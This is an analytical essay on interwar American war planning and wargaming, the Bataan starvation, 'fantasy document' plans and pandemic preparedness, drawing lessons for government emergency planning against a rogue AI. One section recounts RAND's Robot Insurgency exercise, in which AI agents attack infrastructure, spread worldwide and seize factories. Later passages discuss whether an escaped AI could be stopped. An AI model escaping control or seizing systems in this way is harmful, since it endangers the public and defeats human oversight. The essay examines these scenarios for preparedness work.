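The damage tables looked scientific but depended on facts that American officers did not know, such as how thick a Japanese ship's deck armour was, how well its shells worked and how good Japan's torpedoes were. One ordnance officer complained bitterly in a paper that the college taught people to fight using details of the enemy that nobody had. The rules also left out most strokes of luck, and would not have allowed the British battlecruiser *Hood* to blow up as it did in 1941.

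Sometimes the errors were convenient. Admiral William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, overstated the power of British guns. This made the Washington naval treaty of 1922 look bad for the United States, which was what he wanted to show. With the correct figures, the American fleet did rather better.

Information about Japan got worse as the war came closer. Pyke (2017) finds that American observers had an accurate picture of Japanese air power in the 1920s, when Japan was still fairly open and its air services relied on Western help. After 1937 they knew almost nothing about it. Students therefore played against Japan most often in the years when they knew least about it.

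All this makes it hard to accept the most famous tribute to the games. In a lecture at Newport in 1960, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, said that students had fought Japan there in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". He was a guest complimenting his hosts, fifteen years after the war. He made an exception for the kamikaze pilots, who deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships, but Pearl Harbor and the Japanese torpedoes were surprises too. In *Wargaming the Pacific*, Logel calls the tribute a myth and says that the college corresponded with the retired Nimitz over the wording, which became fixed in 1962.

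Nimitz had made a more modest claim on 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, when he was head of the Navy's personnel bureau. He told the graduating class that Newport had "strengthened and regularized" their reasoning, so that officers working far apart could reach decisions that fitted a general plan. Logel, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, similarly argues that the games taught "habits of mind" and did not predict events. Nimitz's remarks were only a graduation speech, but they are better evidence than the tribute because he could not yet know how the war would turn out.

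Winners often praise their training, as Japanese naval leaders did when they credited war games with their victory over Russia in 1905, which CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* recounts. They kept gaming and still lost the Pacific War. They used games to improve the attack on Pearl Harbor, but before Midway, according to CIMSEC, bias distorted the results, and the leaders did not look more closely at a critical part of the plan. If gaming helps, its value must depend heavily on whether the players' superiors will accept an unwelcome result.

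### Talent or teaching

By Bruscino's count, more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 American generals in 1945 were graduates of the Army War College. So were 29 of the 34 Army generals who commanded a corps during the war, and 12 of the roughly 15 officers who led the largest combat commands.

These figures are weak evidence of what the teaching achieved. Most students first had to graduate from the highly competitive staff college at Fort Leavenworth, where Eisenhower had come top of his class. Attending the War College then marked an officer out for senior posts. Its graduates would probably have dominated the high command whatever they had been taught there.

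The share of top jobs held by graduates can be a misleading measure of how well they were taught, as the First World War shows. Calvert (2018), in *Sowing the Seeds of Victory*, reports that graduates held 45% of the posts commanding divisions and larger formations. Their superiors praised them. Yet the secretary of war's report for 1919 found that the Army's schools had prepared officers poorly and that the War College's graduates needed a broader understanding of war.

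*Training vs. Education at the Army War College* (Petty, 2014) tries to show that the teaching caused the success. Petty identifies three features that the college kept from 1903 to 1940: close ties to the Army's planning staff, work in committees, and problems taken from the real world. These features may well have helped, but the college also chose promising officers throughout the period, so Petty cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. A fairer test would compare graduates with equally promising officers who never attended. MacArthur, Joseph Stilwell and Lucian Truscott all held very large commands without attending, but three people are too few to settle the question.

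The Royal Navy offers a rough comparison. According to Friedman's essay for the Hoover Institution, students at its staff course in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. The Royal Navy carried out some effective carrier operations in the war, but its record in the air was generally undistinguished. This fits the idea that gaming taught American officers to use aircraft. But the Royal Air Force controlled the British fleet's aircraft for most of the interwar period, which would have held the Navy back regardless of how its officers trained.

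The most convincing effects are fairly small. In 1953, as president, Eisenhower set up rival teams to study policy towards the Soviet Union, with instructions to prepare "as for a War College project". He had clearly kept the method for 25 years. Selection probably explains most of the graduates' share of high posts, while the teaching gave them a common way of working and some familiarity with problems they had not yet met.

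### What fighting Britain added

For the Army, a war with Britain was a better exercise than a war with Japan. War Plan Orange gave most soldiers little to do beyond holding Manila Bay. War Plan Red required the Army to mobilise millions of men, move whole field armies and protect the industrial north-east. The faculty also told the class of 1928 to assume that Britain would have at least one ally in the Americas. Planning for Red was much closer to what the Army had to do in Europe after 1941.

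The Navy had less to gain from gaming a war with Britain. The British fleet was a demanding opponent in a battle between big ships, but officers learned about distance, bases and repairs from the games against Japan, and these turned out to matter more. Nobody seems to have compared students who fought Britain in the games with those who fought only Japan.

Even for the Army, Red was useful because the enemy was large, and that enemy did not have to be British. Once the college began using a German coalition in the mid-1930s, students could practise the same work against a more likely opponent. An implausible scenario can therefore be the best available for training, but only until somebody thinks of a plausible one that is equally demanding.

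### Eisenhower on plans and planning

On 14 November 1957 Eisenhower told a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." His listeners were mostly business executives who had agreed to take government posts in an emergency. He warned them that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned. The usual reading, given in the Alexander Hamilton Society's note on Gole's book, is that a peacetime plan will only partly fit the real war, but planning produces solutions people can adapt.

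The conclusions of Eisenhower's own class support his view. In 1928, sixteen years before he commanded the Normandy landings, its members concluded that joint Army and Navy landings "were likely to fail", but that officers should study them because there might one day be no alternative.

A written plan can be useful to people who had no part in writing it. An official who has to shut down a data centre at night would find a list of telephone numbers useful. But if most of the value is in the training that comes from planning, only the people who write or revise the plan get it. Successive classes at the Army War College each wrote their own plan for Red, although the earlier ones were available. A government that wanted the same benefit for AI would have to keep making new officials write or revise plans, even if it already had a good one.

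### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND tried something similar for a rogue AI, on a much smaller scale, in an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack. Over two months starting in the spring of 2025, it ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times with different players. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser.

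Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who sit on such a committee, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. The mix varied a lot between groups. The third had eleven analysts and one person with government experience, while the fourth had only current and former officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and almost every decision depended on knowing. Players who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were to blame, players wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was to blame, they needed China's help immediately to shut down networks. A government that began by mobilising against China would find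 it very hard to ask for that help a week later.

The players therefore looked for no-regret measures, those worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

By the second turn, the players knew that AI agents were to blame, and the agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organise any response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players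 thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The players wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the compromised systems. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. They could not say which systems the government could switch off or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

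The players' wish for a plan is weak evidence that the government should have one. RAND designed the exercise partly to find out which playbooks players would ask for, and people in an imaginary disaster will naturally ask for help. The scenario also assumed that the agents had already spread almost beyond control, so the exercise can't show how likely that is. It is more telling that experienced officials did not know what they could shut down, a problem they would also have in an ordinary cyberattack.

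### Newport and RAND compared

| | Naval War College games | RAND exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | More than 300 games in about twenty years | Four runs of two hours, with different players |
| Opposition | Other students, trying to win | A prepared scenario |
| Outcomes | Umpires, rules and damage tables | Fixed in advance by the designers |
| Players' later work | Often war planning or command | Mostly analysis, with some officials |

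Repeating the exercises helped RAND's researchers more than the players. The researchers could see which worries came up in every group, but each player took part only once. At the end, players looked back at their first decisions, which was a brief version of Newport's critique. A naval student could also think about a mistake and try something else in the next game.

The lack of an opponent is a more serious weakness, because the players could discover that they disagreed or lacked information, but not that a plan they all liked would fail.

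It would be easy to add an opponent but hard to decide who wins. Newport's umpires could look up a gun's range, even if the figure was sometimes wrong. Nobody has reliable figures for how fast a rogue AI would spread or how well it would hide. The break-in at Hugging Face provides a few figures, but another system might behave quite differently. An umpire who invented the rest could make the AI unbeatable or harmless, just as Sims made British guns too strong.

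The 1933 game suggests a way round this. Its most important result depended on how many docks the Americans had in the Philippines, which they could count, rather than on secret details of Japanese ships. A game about a rogue AI could have equally solid rules for the human side, such as how long a cloud company takes to suspend an account, who can authorise it at night, and how many hours a hospital can manage without its network. Designers could find out most of these by asking. They could then give the opposing team several sets of abilities to see which plans failed against all of them.

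RAND plans to move partly in this direction by running the scenario again with better-developed options, and it may give players the means to identify the attacker quickly. In other exercises it may give players finished playbooks to criticise, as students at the Army War College did with the plans of earlier classes.

A government would still have no control over where the players went next. The Navy could send a student from Newport straight to its war plans division, but RAND's players went back to their previous work. Senior political appointees also tend to leave when the president does. If a government wanted the exercises to train people for a real emergency, it would do better to fill most of the seats with civil servants, duty officers and company engineers, who are more likely to still be in their jobs when one happens.

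## What standing plans cost the organisations that keep them

Officers learned from the colour plans, but the work also took up their time. The eight officers of the Joint Planning Committee could not work on anything else while they were redrafting War Plan Orange. A standing plan can also stop matching the forces meant to carry it out, give departments an argument for more money, and lead people to believe that a danger has been dealt with when it hasn't. The American defence of the Philippines under War Plan Orange suffered from all four problems, and 78,000 starving men surrendered in April 1942.

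### The work of keeping a plan

According to *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, the planners told the Joint Board that the 1924 version of War Plan Orange had taken more than three years of intensive study. They then argued for a single commander over both services in a war with Japan, but the board rejected the idea twice, and they replaced it with a promise of "mutual cooperation".

In 1926 the planners revised the plan to clear up its ambiguities. Within weeks they wanted to change it again, so the board ordered a new plan, which the planners finished in 1928. They produced further versions in 1935, 1936 and 1938.

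Nobody seems to have added up the hours spent on standing plans. In the 1920s, American war plans probably took little time from other work, because planners in a small peacetime army had little else to do. By late 1937 they were taking time from much more pressing work. Japan was invading China, Germany and Italy were becoming dangerous, and the United States needed plans for a war against several powers at once. The joint Army-Navy planning committee instead spent the winter on Orange, a plan for a war with Japan alone. Its Army and Navy members twice failed to agree and wrote rival versions, so its parent board gave the job to one general and one admiral, who took another month. About a year later the board ordered the Rainbow plans, which replaced their work.

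Modern planners have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Loftus complains in War Room that the many contingency plans of America's regional commands cover only the immediate response to a conflict. He says the Joint Staff in Washington lacks the time, people and resources to plan a whole war, partly because planning for peacetime competition takes up so much of its attention. Loftus wants more planning, but his complaint suggests that an organisation can be too busy with smaller plans to write the one it most needs.

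### "An act of madness"

In 1913 American planners thought the Philippine garrison would have to hold out for three or four months before the fleet arrived. After the First World War, Japan acquired islands along the fleet's route, and the United States agreed by treaty not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines. In 1922 Navy planners concluded that Japan could take the Philippines before the fleet got there, so the garrison's job would be to inflict heavy losses on the invaders.

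Leonard Wood, the governor-general of the Philippines and a former Army chief of staff, was appalled. He told the secretary of war that giving up the islands would end in national dishonour and that planners should keep working on the problem until they found an answer, though he did not suggest one. The estimate that reached the Joint Board in 1923 avoided the question of abandoning the Philippines and treated holding Manila Bay as essential.

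Morton calls the resulting plan "more a statement of hopes than a realistic appraisal". Fewer than 15,000 men were stationed in the islands. The west coast was to send another 50,000 when war began, but that was more than a third of the entire Army. By 1928 the Army estimated that Japan could land 300,000 men within a month. The Americans had 11,000 soldiers, about 6,000 local police, nine bombers and eleven fighters to meet them.

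The strongest protest came from Brigadier General Stanley Embick, who commanded the fortified island of Corregidor at the mouth of Manila Bay and would have had to carry out part of the plan. In April 1933 he wrote that sending the fleet early to the Philippines "would be literally an act of madness". Corregidor could probably hold out for a year, but Japanese troops could reach Manila by land and make the harbour useless for repairing ships. The fleet would therefore have to capture and build bases on its way across the Pacific, which Embick thought would take two or three years. He and his superior in Manila advised the government to withdraw from the Far East and defend a line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama.

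Army planners in Washington replied that the plan did not require the fleet to leave at once, and that the Navy now preferred to advance step by step. Capturing islands along the way would make the fleet's voyage safer, which answered the charge of madness and made the naval half of Orange more realistic. But each stop would also lengthen the siege of Manila Bay, which worsened the garrison's position and made the Army's half of the plan less realistic.

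In March 1934 the Army and Navy commanders in the Philippines wrote jointly to Washington. Congress had just promised the islands independence by 1946, and the commanders said they could not carry out their missions with the forces they had. They asked the government either to send enough men and build a proper base, or to keep only the troops it needed for public order until independence. Only the president and Congress could make that choice. The Joint Board answered that reinforcements would come as planned.

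Embick then became head of the Army's War Plans Division and continued the argument there. In 1936 the planners compromised by reducing the garrison's task to holding the entrance to Manila Bay, and the Army's own plan no longer provided for reinforcements. The joint plan of February 1938, which Embick helped to write, kept the defence of the bay but left out how long the fleet would take to arrive. Morton reads this omission as "a tacit admission" that the planners did not expect the position to hold.

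The planners were not entirely to blame for this, because they could not abandon the Philippines by themselves, and the garrison needed some instructions as long as it was there. The plan's worst effect was probably on the politicians. Congress did not want to leave the islands or pay for their defence, and as long as the services had an approved plan, nobody forced it to choose.

### Plans as arguments for ships and money

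The Army and the Navy each favoured the strategy that suited them. Withdrawing to the line through Hawaii would have spared the Army from defending a distant outpost with too few men, but it would have left the Navy little to do beyond patrolling and repelling attacks. The Navy's members of the planning committee insisted on an offensive in the western Pacific, which would also require a large fleet. In February 1938 Admiral Leahy told a Senate committee that injuring the enemy far from American shores was "the only correct strategy".

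Officers on both sides may have sincerely believed what they said, but a planner who wants ships has a reason to choose assumptions that require them. In 1937 the Navy's planners assumed that factories would quickly supply whatever the war needed, and that the United States would have allies if Germany and Italy helped Japan, though they admitted they could not predict what those allies would contribute. More cautious assumptions would have made their offensive much harder to justify.

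But using a plan to argue for money can be legitimate. The two commanders who wrote from the Philippines in 1934 compared the plan with their forces and reported the gap, as a government should want them to. In December 1938 a naval board similarly recommended a fortified base on Guam, which it said would make the Philippines practically immune from attack. That was probably exaggerated, but Guam was almost defenceless. Congress refused for fear of offending Japan.

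### The change of plan in 1941

The last local version of Orange, WPO-3, was ready in April 1941. *Prewar Plans, Japanese and American*, a chapter of Morton's official history of the Philippine campaign, describes it as "completely outdated" in its strategy, because it assumed Japan would be America's only enemy. Its tactics were excellent. The planners expected about 100,000 Japanese troops to attack in December or January with less than 48 hours' warning. The defenders would delay them on the main island, Luzon, then withdraw to Bataan, a mountainous peninsula on Manila Bay, and hold out for six months.

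WPO-3 did not cover what would happen after six months. According to Morton, nobody in authority believed the fleet would arrive by then. Naval officers thought it would need at least two years, and there was no schedule for sending men or supplies. Army planners privately expected the garrison to run out of supplies and surrender.

Douglas MacArthur, who took command of American forces in the Far East in July, thought the plan was defeatist. On 1 October he told Washington that he would soon have 200,000 men, most of them Filipino reservists, and could defend all the islands. The Joint Board agreed in November. On 3 December, five days before Japan attacked, MacArthur ordered his commanders to hold the beaches "at all costs" and not withdraw.

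The new plan lasted until 23 December, when MacArthur's headquarters told its commanders that WPO-3 was back in effect. Japanese troops had landed in strength the day before, and the reservists could not stop them. *The Withdrawal Begins* explains that the commanders needed hardly any further orders. Officers who had served in the islands for six months knew WPO-3, and earlier staffs had chosen a series of defensive lines during manoeuvres, each about a night's march from the next. The army used these lines to slow the Japanese and reached Bataan largely intact.

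The Army did not start moving food and other supplies to Bataan as soon as war broke out, as the old plan required. It had instead sent them towards the beaches to support MacArthur's new plan. Morton gives the resulting figures in *Setting the Stage*.

| | Under the old plan | In January 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| People to feed on Bataan | 43,000 soldiers | Almost 80,000 soldiers and about 26,000 civilians |
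| Time to move the main supplies | From the outbreak of war | About a week |
| Food in store | Enough for six months | About 30 days' field rations for 100,000 people |

Some of the shortage came from administrative rules and orders rather than strategy. The Philippine government banned moving rice between provinces, and permission to break the rule came too late to save ten million pounds of rice at Cabanatuan, enough to give everyone on Bataan ten ounces a day for about five months. An officer planned to take 2,000 cases of canned food from Japanese companies, until MacArthur's headquarters threatened him with a court martial. The army had practised its retreat in peacetime, and if it had also practised moving the rice, somebody would probably have discovered the ban.

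MacArthur put everyone on half rations on 5 January. In peacetime, an American soldier received 71 ounces of food a day. By 25 March, he was getting about 15 ounces on days when the meat was canned, according to *The Battling Bastards*. Some units overstated their numbers to draw extra food. By the surrender on 9 April, the troops were living on about 800 calories a day, and most had lost an estimated 30% of their body weight, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Cost of Being Unprepared*.

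They starved because MacArthur abandoned the sensible part of the old plan, stocking Bataan, along with the part he disliked, and his new army then doubled the number of soldiers to feed. Keeping an unrealistic plan was not the cause. If the Army had moved everything the plan called for, the food would have fed the larger number of people for about 73 days, or nearly five months on half rations, which was longer than the three-month siege. But more food could only have postponed the surrender, because no fleet was coming.

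### What the garrison heard

Even after its food ran out, the garrison in the Philippines still believed that help would come. On 3 January 1942 Dwight Eisenhower, of the War Plans Division, reported to the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that major reinforcements could not arrive before the garrison fell. Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote of the report in his diary, "It is a bad kind of paper to be lying around", and added that everybody knew the chances were poor but there was no use in saying so beforehand.

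Klimow, an Army officer, writes in *Lying to the Troops* that Marshall apparently never showed the report to MacArthur. He sent encouraging messages instead. MacArthur told his soldiers that thousands of men and hundreds of planes were on their way, and did not correct this when he learned it was untrue. Klimow argues that the deception was wrong and that local commanders might have done better with the truth. One survivor disagreed, saying that a commander can't create doubts in a war.

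Klimow's practical claim is hard to test, since the men may have fought longer because they had hope. But these false promises were made in an emergency, when Washington had few good choices. The omission in WPO-3 was harder to excuse, because planners had known since at least 1933 that relief might take years and had time to ask the government what it wanted the garrison to do when the food ran out.

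### Plans written to reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke says many organisations write plans of this kind, which he calls "fantasy documents". His cases include plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a nuclear accident, and cleaning up enormous oil spills. He argues that these plans have no chance of success but make organisations and the public feel that somebody is in control. The people who write the plans may believe in them too.

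Clarke contrasts fantasy documents with ordinary working plans. A fire brigade's plan for a house fire draws on experience of thousands of fires, and the brigade soon finds out if the plan is wrong. Planners have no such experience of the week after a nuclear war, so they tend to compare it with something more familiar, for instance by treating flight from a nuclear attack as a larger version of flight from a hurricane. Clarke counts such comparisons among the main signs of a fantasy document, along with a lack of relevant experience and promises far beyond anything the organisation has done.

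Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, stresses that organisations often do this unrealistic planning to reassure outsiders. A company may need a plan before a regulator will let it operate. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, for example, needed a credible evacuation plan to get a licence. Clarke and Perrow, who examine the case, argue that organisations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves as well as to others. The plan may then increase the danger, because without it the organisation might not have been allowed to take the risk. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and reported that he would apply the label to most corporate contingency plans.

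An obvious weakness of the theory is that an honest first plan for an unprecedented event can look much like a fantasy, because it will rest on little experience and borrow ideas from elsewhere. The difference may only appear when somebody finds a serious fault. An owner who wants the plan to work will change it or find the missing resources, while one who mainly wants reassurance will leave it alone.

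By this test, Clarke's label of fantasy fits some parts of War Plan Orange better than others. The plan was secret, so it can't have reassured the public, but the Joint Board kept promising reinforcements after two commanders had told it that the plan would fail. The withdrawal to Bataan, in the same plan, worked well because officers had walked over the ground.

### Influenza plans and a coronavirus

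Before Covid-19, many people thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that this was badly mistaken and that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it was mostly about coping with illness and death, and gave little attention to preventing infections or to what severe restrictions would do to society. When a coronavirus arrived in 2020, ministers largely abandoned it.

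In October 2016 the British government tested its plans for a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation involving more than 950 people. The organisers reported that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with such a pandemic, and made 22 recommendations. Officials had completed eight of them by June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to another contingency plan, for leaving the European Union without an agreement.

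Clarke's theory explains some of this. Officials treated an unknown disease as a form of one they knew, and having a strategy made Britain seem safer than it was. But influenza had caused several pandemics, so the comparison was much better founded than one between a nuclear war and a hurricane. Cygnus also produced frank and unwelcome findings about gaps in Britain's preparations, and a draft law that followed from the exercise helped officials write the emergency legislation of 2020. The main failure was that the government knew about the gaps and did not close most of them.

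In 2016 US President Barack Obama's National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage and the agencies that should answer them, and it named new coronaviruses as a possible threat. In March 2020 Politico reported that the Trump administration had not followed the playbook. An official replied that it was dated and that later policies had replaced it.

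It's unclear how much the playbook would have helped. A list of questions does not produce tests or masks, and a president can ignore good advice even when it is written down. But an administration about to leave office wrote the playbook, and the next one had no particular reason to keep it up to date, so it never properly became a standing plan.

### Whether testing is the answer

One reply to Clarke is that weak plans are a reason to test plans, and that an organisation with no plan would do worse. The Covid-19 Inquiry took this view. It asked the government for a new pandemic strategy covering more kinds of disease, a national exercise at least every three years, published findings, and outsiders to challenge official assumptions.

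This is mostly persuasive. A test would have exposed the rule about Philippine rice, and Cygnus did expose gaps in hospitals and social care. But a test is only useful if somebody acts on the result, and organisations often don't. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that the reports that follow disasters are often fantasies too. Officials produce them to prove that they have "done something", and it is hard to check whether anyone has learned anything. A government could easily follow a fantasy plan with an exercise and a list of improvements that are also only for show.

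The best protection is to make the improvements easy to count and give somebody outside the department the power to ask about them. After Cygnus, anyone with the list of recommendations could have seen that most were unfinished, but the public couldn't because the government did not publish the report until October 2020. Testing also takes staff time. Three days of work by 950 people comes to about 2,850 working days, not counting preparation.

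### Scarce experts and short-lived plans

A plan for a rogue AI would need fewer people than a plan for a pandemic, but they would be harder to find. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, observes that technical knowledge of advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. The companies lack knowledge of national security and have little commercial reason to acquire it. A useful plan would need people from the companies and the government to work together.

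Exercises need not take much staff time. If 20 company engineers spent two days on an exercise four times a year, the total would be 160 working days, less than one full-time job. But the government would probably want the same few people each time, the ones who build the monitoring and shutdown systems the plan depends on. It would make sense to use them only for the technical parts and let civil servants work out who calls whom.

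Such a plan could also go out of date much faster than Orange did. CNAS warns that AI is developing far faster than policy is usually made. A playbook built around the kill switch OpenAI had in September 2026 would have been out of date by November. Government offices change too. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the US AI Safety Institute might regularly interview company employees. By the time CNAS published its report sixteen months later, the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

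Other facts in a plan change little from year to year, such as a hospital's need for electricity or a minister's legal powers. Planners could put these in the main document and the technical details in a short annex, which the companies would have to update whenever they changed their systems. WPO-3 lasted well for a similar reason, because the mountains and rivers of Luzon were the same even after the strategy around the plan had become obsolete.

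### Who would be in charge

In 1924 neither the Army nor the Navy would accept a single commander, and American AI policy has a similar problem with more candidates for the lead role. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead on AI risks, with a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. Wasil and colleagues propose a new AI emergency unit. The Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI draft would each put emergency shutdowns under a different cabinet secretary. The director of national intelligence chairs the president's task force.

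Each department has some claim to the job, and each would gain staff and money if it got it. A cybersecurity agency is likely to see a rogue AI as a kind of hacker, and an intelligence agency may first suspect a foreign government. These are reasonable guesses, but an agency that puts its own speciality at the centre of the plan also strengthens its case for a larger budget. CNAS recommends clearer leadership and regular reports to Congress, and Wasil and colleagues also want the government to clarify each agency's duties. They are right, but planners can't make that decision themselves. The Joint Planning Committee twice argued for a single commander, and its superiors rejected the idea both times.

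### Whether a plan takes attention from prevention

Some critics think that focusing on extreme AI risks takes attention away from present ones. An editorial in the journal Nature complained in June 2023 that talk of an AI doomsday was distracting people from harms that AI was already causing. The editorial was criticising the public debate in general, not emergency plans, but its argument easily extends to an official who has one afternoon for AI and spends it on rogue systems.

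The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risks from AI distracts people from immediate harms. Their experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risks worried more about them, but no less about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about governments, because an official can worry about two problems and have time to work on only one. The British officials who moved from pandemics to Brexit, for example, presumably still cared about pandemics.

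Some people who take the danger very seriously have a different objection. They argue that there might be no good way to stop a capable AI system once it escaped, as Vermeer's study of the last resorts suggests, so governments should focus on preventing an escape. They also argue that a response plan could do harm by making an escape seem survivable. Clarke and Perrow's argument about Shoreham applies here, because a company could point to a government's emergency plan as a reason to keep building systems it did not know how to control.

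Wasil and colleagues avoid much of this problem by combining preparation with prevention. They want auditors inside AI companies, a hotline for worried employees, who in their loss-of-control scenario don't know whom to tell, and better protection for model weights, the files that would let a thief run the system. All three could help before an emergency. CNAS adds that some defences take so long to develop that governments can't wait for clear evidence of a threat. It also warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as accidents did with nuclear power.

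The proposals by Wasil and colleagues show some of Clarke's warning signs. Nobody has experienced a full loss of control, and the proposals borrow openly from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. But Wasil and colleagues state their five main assumptions, among them that developers may be unable to control an AI system's goals, and admit that some threats become much less likely if all five are false. They also call for drills that would reveal faults in the plans. Their willingness to draw attention to these weaknesses suggests that they were not writing only to reassure.

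Such a plan is more likely to give false assurance once a government has adopted it and ministers have stopped reading the assumptions. WPO-3 did not say how Bataan would be relieved, and the planners' superiors did not insist on an answer. A plan for a rogue AI will also have gaps, such as how to remove copies from countries that refuse to help. If officials list these gaps on the first page, ministers will at least find it harder to mistake the plan for a reason to do less about prevention.

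## What others conclude when a plan becomes known

A list of gaps on the first page of a plan would help ministers, but it would also interest outsiders who obtained the plan. Outsiders rarely hear the arguments officials had while writing a plan. They see only that a government prepared for an event, and they may conclude that it expects or even wants the event. The government then has to deny, drop or explain the plan.

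It is reasonable to treat a war plan as evidence of intent. A government that intends to attack a neighbour almost certainly has a plan for doing so, but so do some governments with no such intention. If half of the peaceful governments have such a plan, finding one roughly doubles the odds that its owner means to attack. If only one in fifty does, finding it multiplies the odds by about fifty. A plan is therefore weak evidence of intent if the army plans for everything, and much stronger evidence if it seldom plans.

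### Wilson and the warships

In the spring of 1913 California passed a law that discriminated against Asian landholders, and relations between the United States and Japan became tense. On 15 May the Joint Board voted to move five American warships from the Yangtze River in China to Manila to protect the ships and strengthen the Philippines, as Godin (2004) recounts in *Coordinating Rooks and Bishops*, a history of the board. Until then the board could give advice only when a secretary asked for it, but at the same meeting its members decided that they could also "initiate" business.

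The cabinet discussed the ships the next day. Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan, red in the face, said that officers could not be trusted to decide such things before a war began. President Woodrow Wilson, who was calmer, conceded that the board might be right militarily, but he thought the cabinet also had to consider diplomacy, and he decided against the move.

On 17 May one of the board's admirals, Bradley Fiske, urged Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, to follow the board's advice after all. Shortly after Fiske left, a reporter asked Daniels whether he had approved sending all the ships on the Pacific coast to Hawaii or Manila, far more than the five ships in Godin's account of the vote. Daniels went to the White House, where Wilson told him that the board "had no right to be trying to force a different course" and that he would abolish it if this happened again.

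Wilson seems to have objected more to officers who went on arguing after he had decided than to the planning itself. The reporter's question made their behaviour look worse, because someone had evidently talked to the press.

In May 1914 Wilson gave a spoken order for the board to stop meeting. Godin treats this as a result of the quarrel, but it came a year later and may have had other causes. General Leonard Wood, who had sat on the board, wrote in his diary that April that the men handling Pacific strategy were "simply milling around without any definite policy". The board might have improved with time, but without it the United States entered the First World War in 1917 with no working body to coordinate its Army and Navy plans. The episode therefore probably did more damage to American planning than to relations with Japan.

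Congress did not learn how serious the scare had been until December 1914. A naval aide, Captain Winterhalter, told a House committee that in May 1913 the garrison at Manila had mined the harbours, stocked two years of provisions and stood by its guns night and day. When members asked why anyone had expected an invasion, he said the subject was confidential, and they let it drop, according to *War Scare in the Philippines* (1914), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*. The same facts might have caused an uproar if they had come out in May 1913.

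A better-known story about Wilson's anger dates from the autumn of 1915, when he supposedly read in the Baltimore Sun that the Army's General Staff was planning for a war with Germany. Trembling with rage, he told Henry Breckinridge, the acting secretary of war, to find out whether this was true and, if so, to send every officer on the staff out of Washington.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from the later recollections of General Tasker Bliss, who was not in the room, and appeared in 1931 in Frederick Palmer's book about another secretary of war, Newton Baker. In Bliss's version nobody lost his post, because Bliss pointed out that the law required the staff to make such studies. Breckinridge only had him tell the planners to disguise their work. The story fits Wilson's behaviour in 1913, but it can't explain why he curbed the Joint Board, because the board had stopped meeting more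 than a year before the episode.

### Secret testimony about Canada

In April 1935 the House Military Affairs Committee published testimony that Army officers had given in closed session on a bill to build new air bases. Brigadier General Charles Kilbourne, who had until recently run the Army's War Plans Division, had told the committee that part of the bill was "camouflaged". It described a planned military base near the Canadian border as a stopping place for transcontinental flights, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Chairman Rebuked* (1935).

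Frank Andrews, the general in charge of the Army's new air headquarters, had gone further. He listed places from which an enemy could bomb the United States even if Canada stayed neutral, among them Newfoundland, the Bahamas, Jamaica and Trinidad. The Ashburton Guardian's *Danger Spots* (1935) quoted him as saying that, if the situation was serious enough, "we must be prepared to seize these outlying bases". Andrews was worried that a third country might use the islands, but they were British, and his reason would probably not have reassured British readers.

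On 29 April, President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to the committee's chairman that the officers' remarks did not represent his policy, and that if secret testimony appeared in print again, he would require officers to get his approval before giving any. He added that the government "does not in any of its plans or policies envisage" a change in its friendly relations with any country. Roosevelt (1935), in *Letters Regarding the Perpetuation Peace and Friendship with Canada*, also promised to respect the disarmed border. George Dern, the secretary of war, replied that the officers had given only their personal opinions and had believed their testimony would stay secret.

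The denial was untrue, because War Plan Red, which included an invasion of Canada, was still on file. Roosevelt may not have known this, since members of the previous president's cabinet had approved the plan. Dern is harder to excuse, because his department kept a copy. It is also hard to regard a former head of war planning as a private citizen giving his own opinions.

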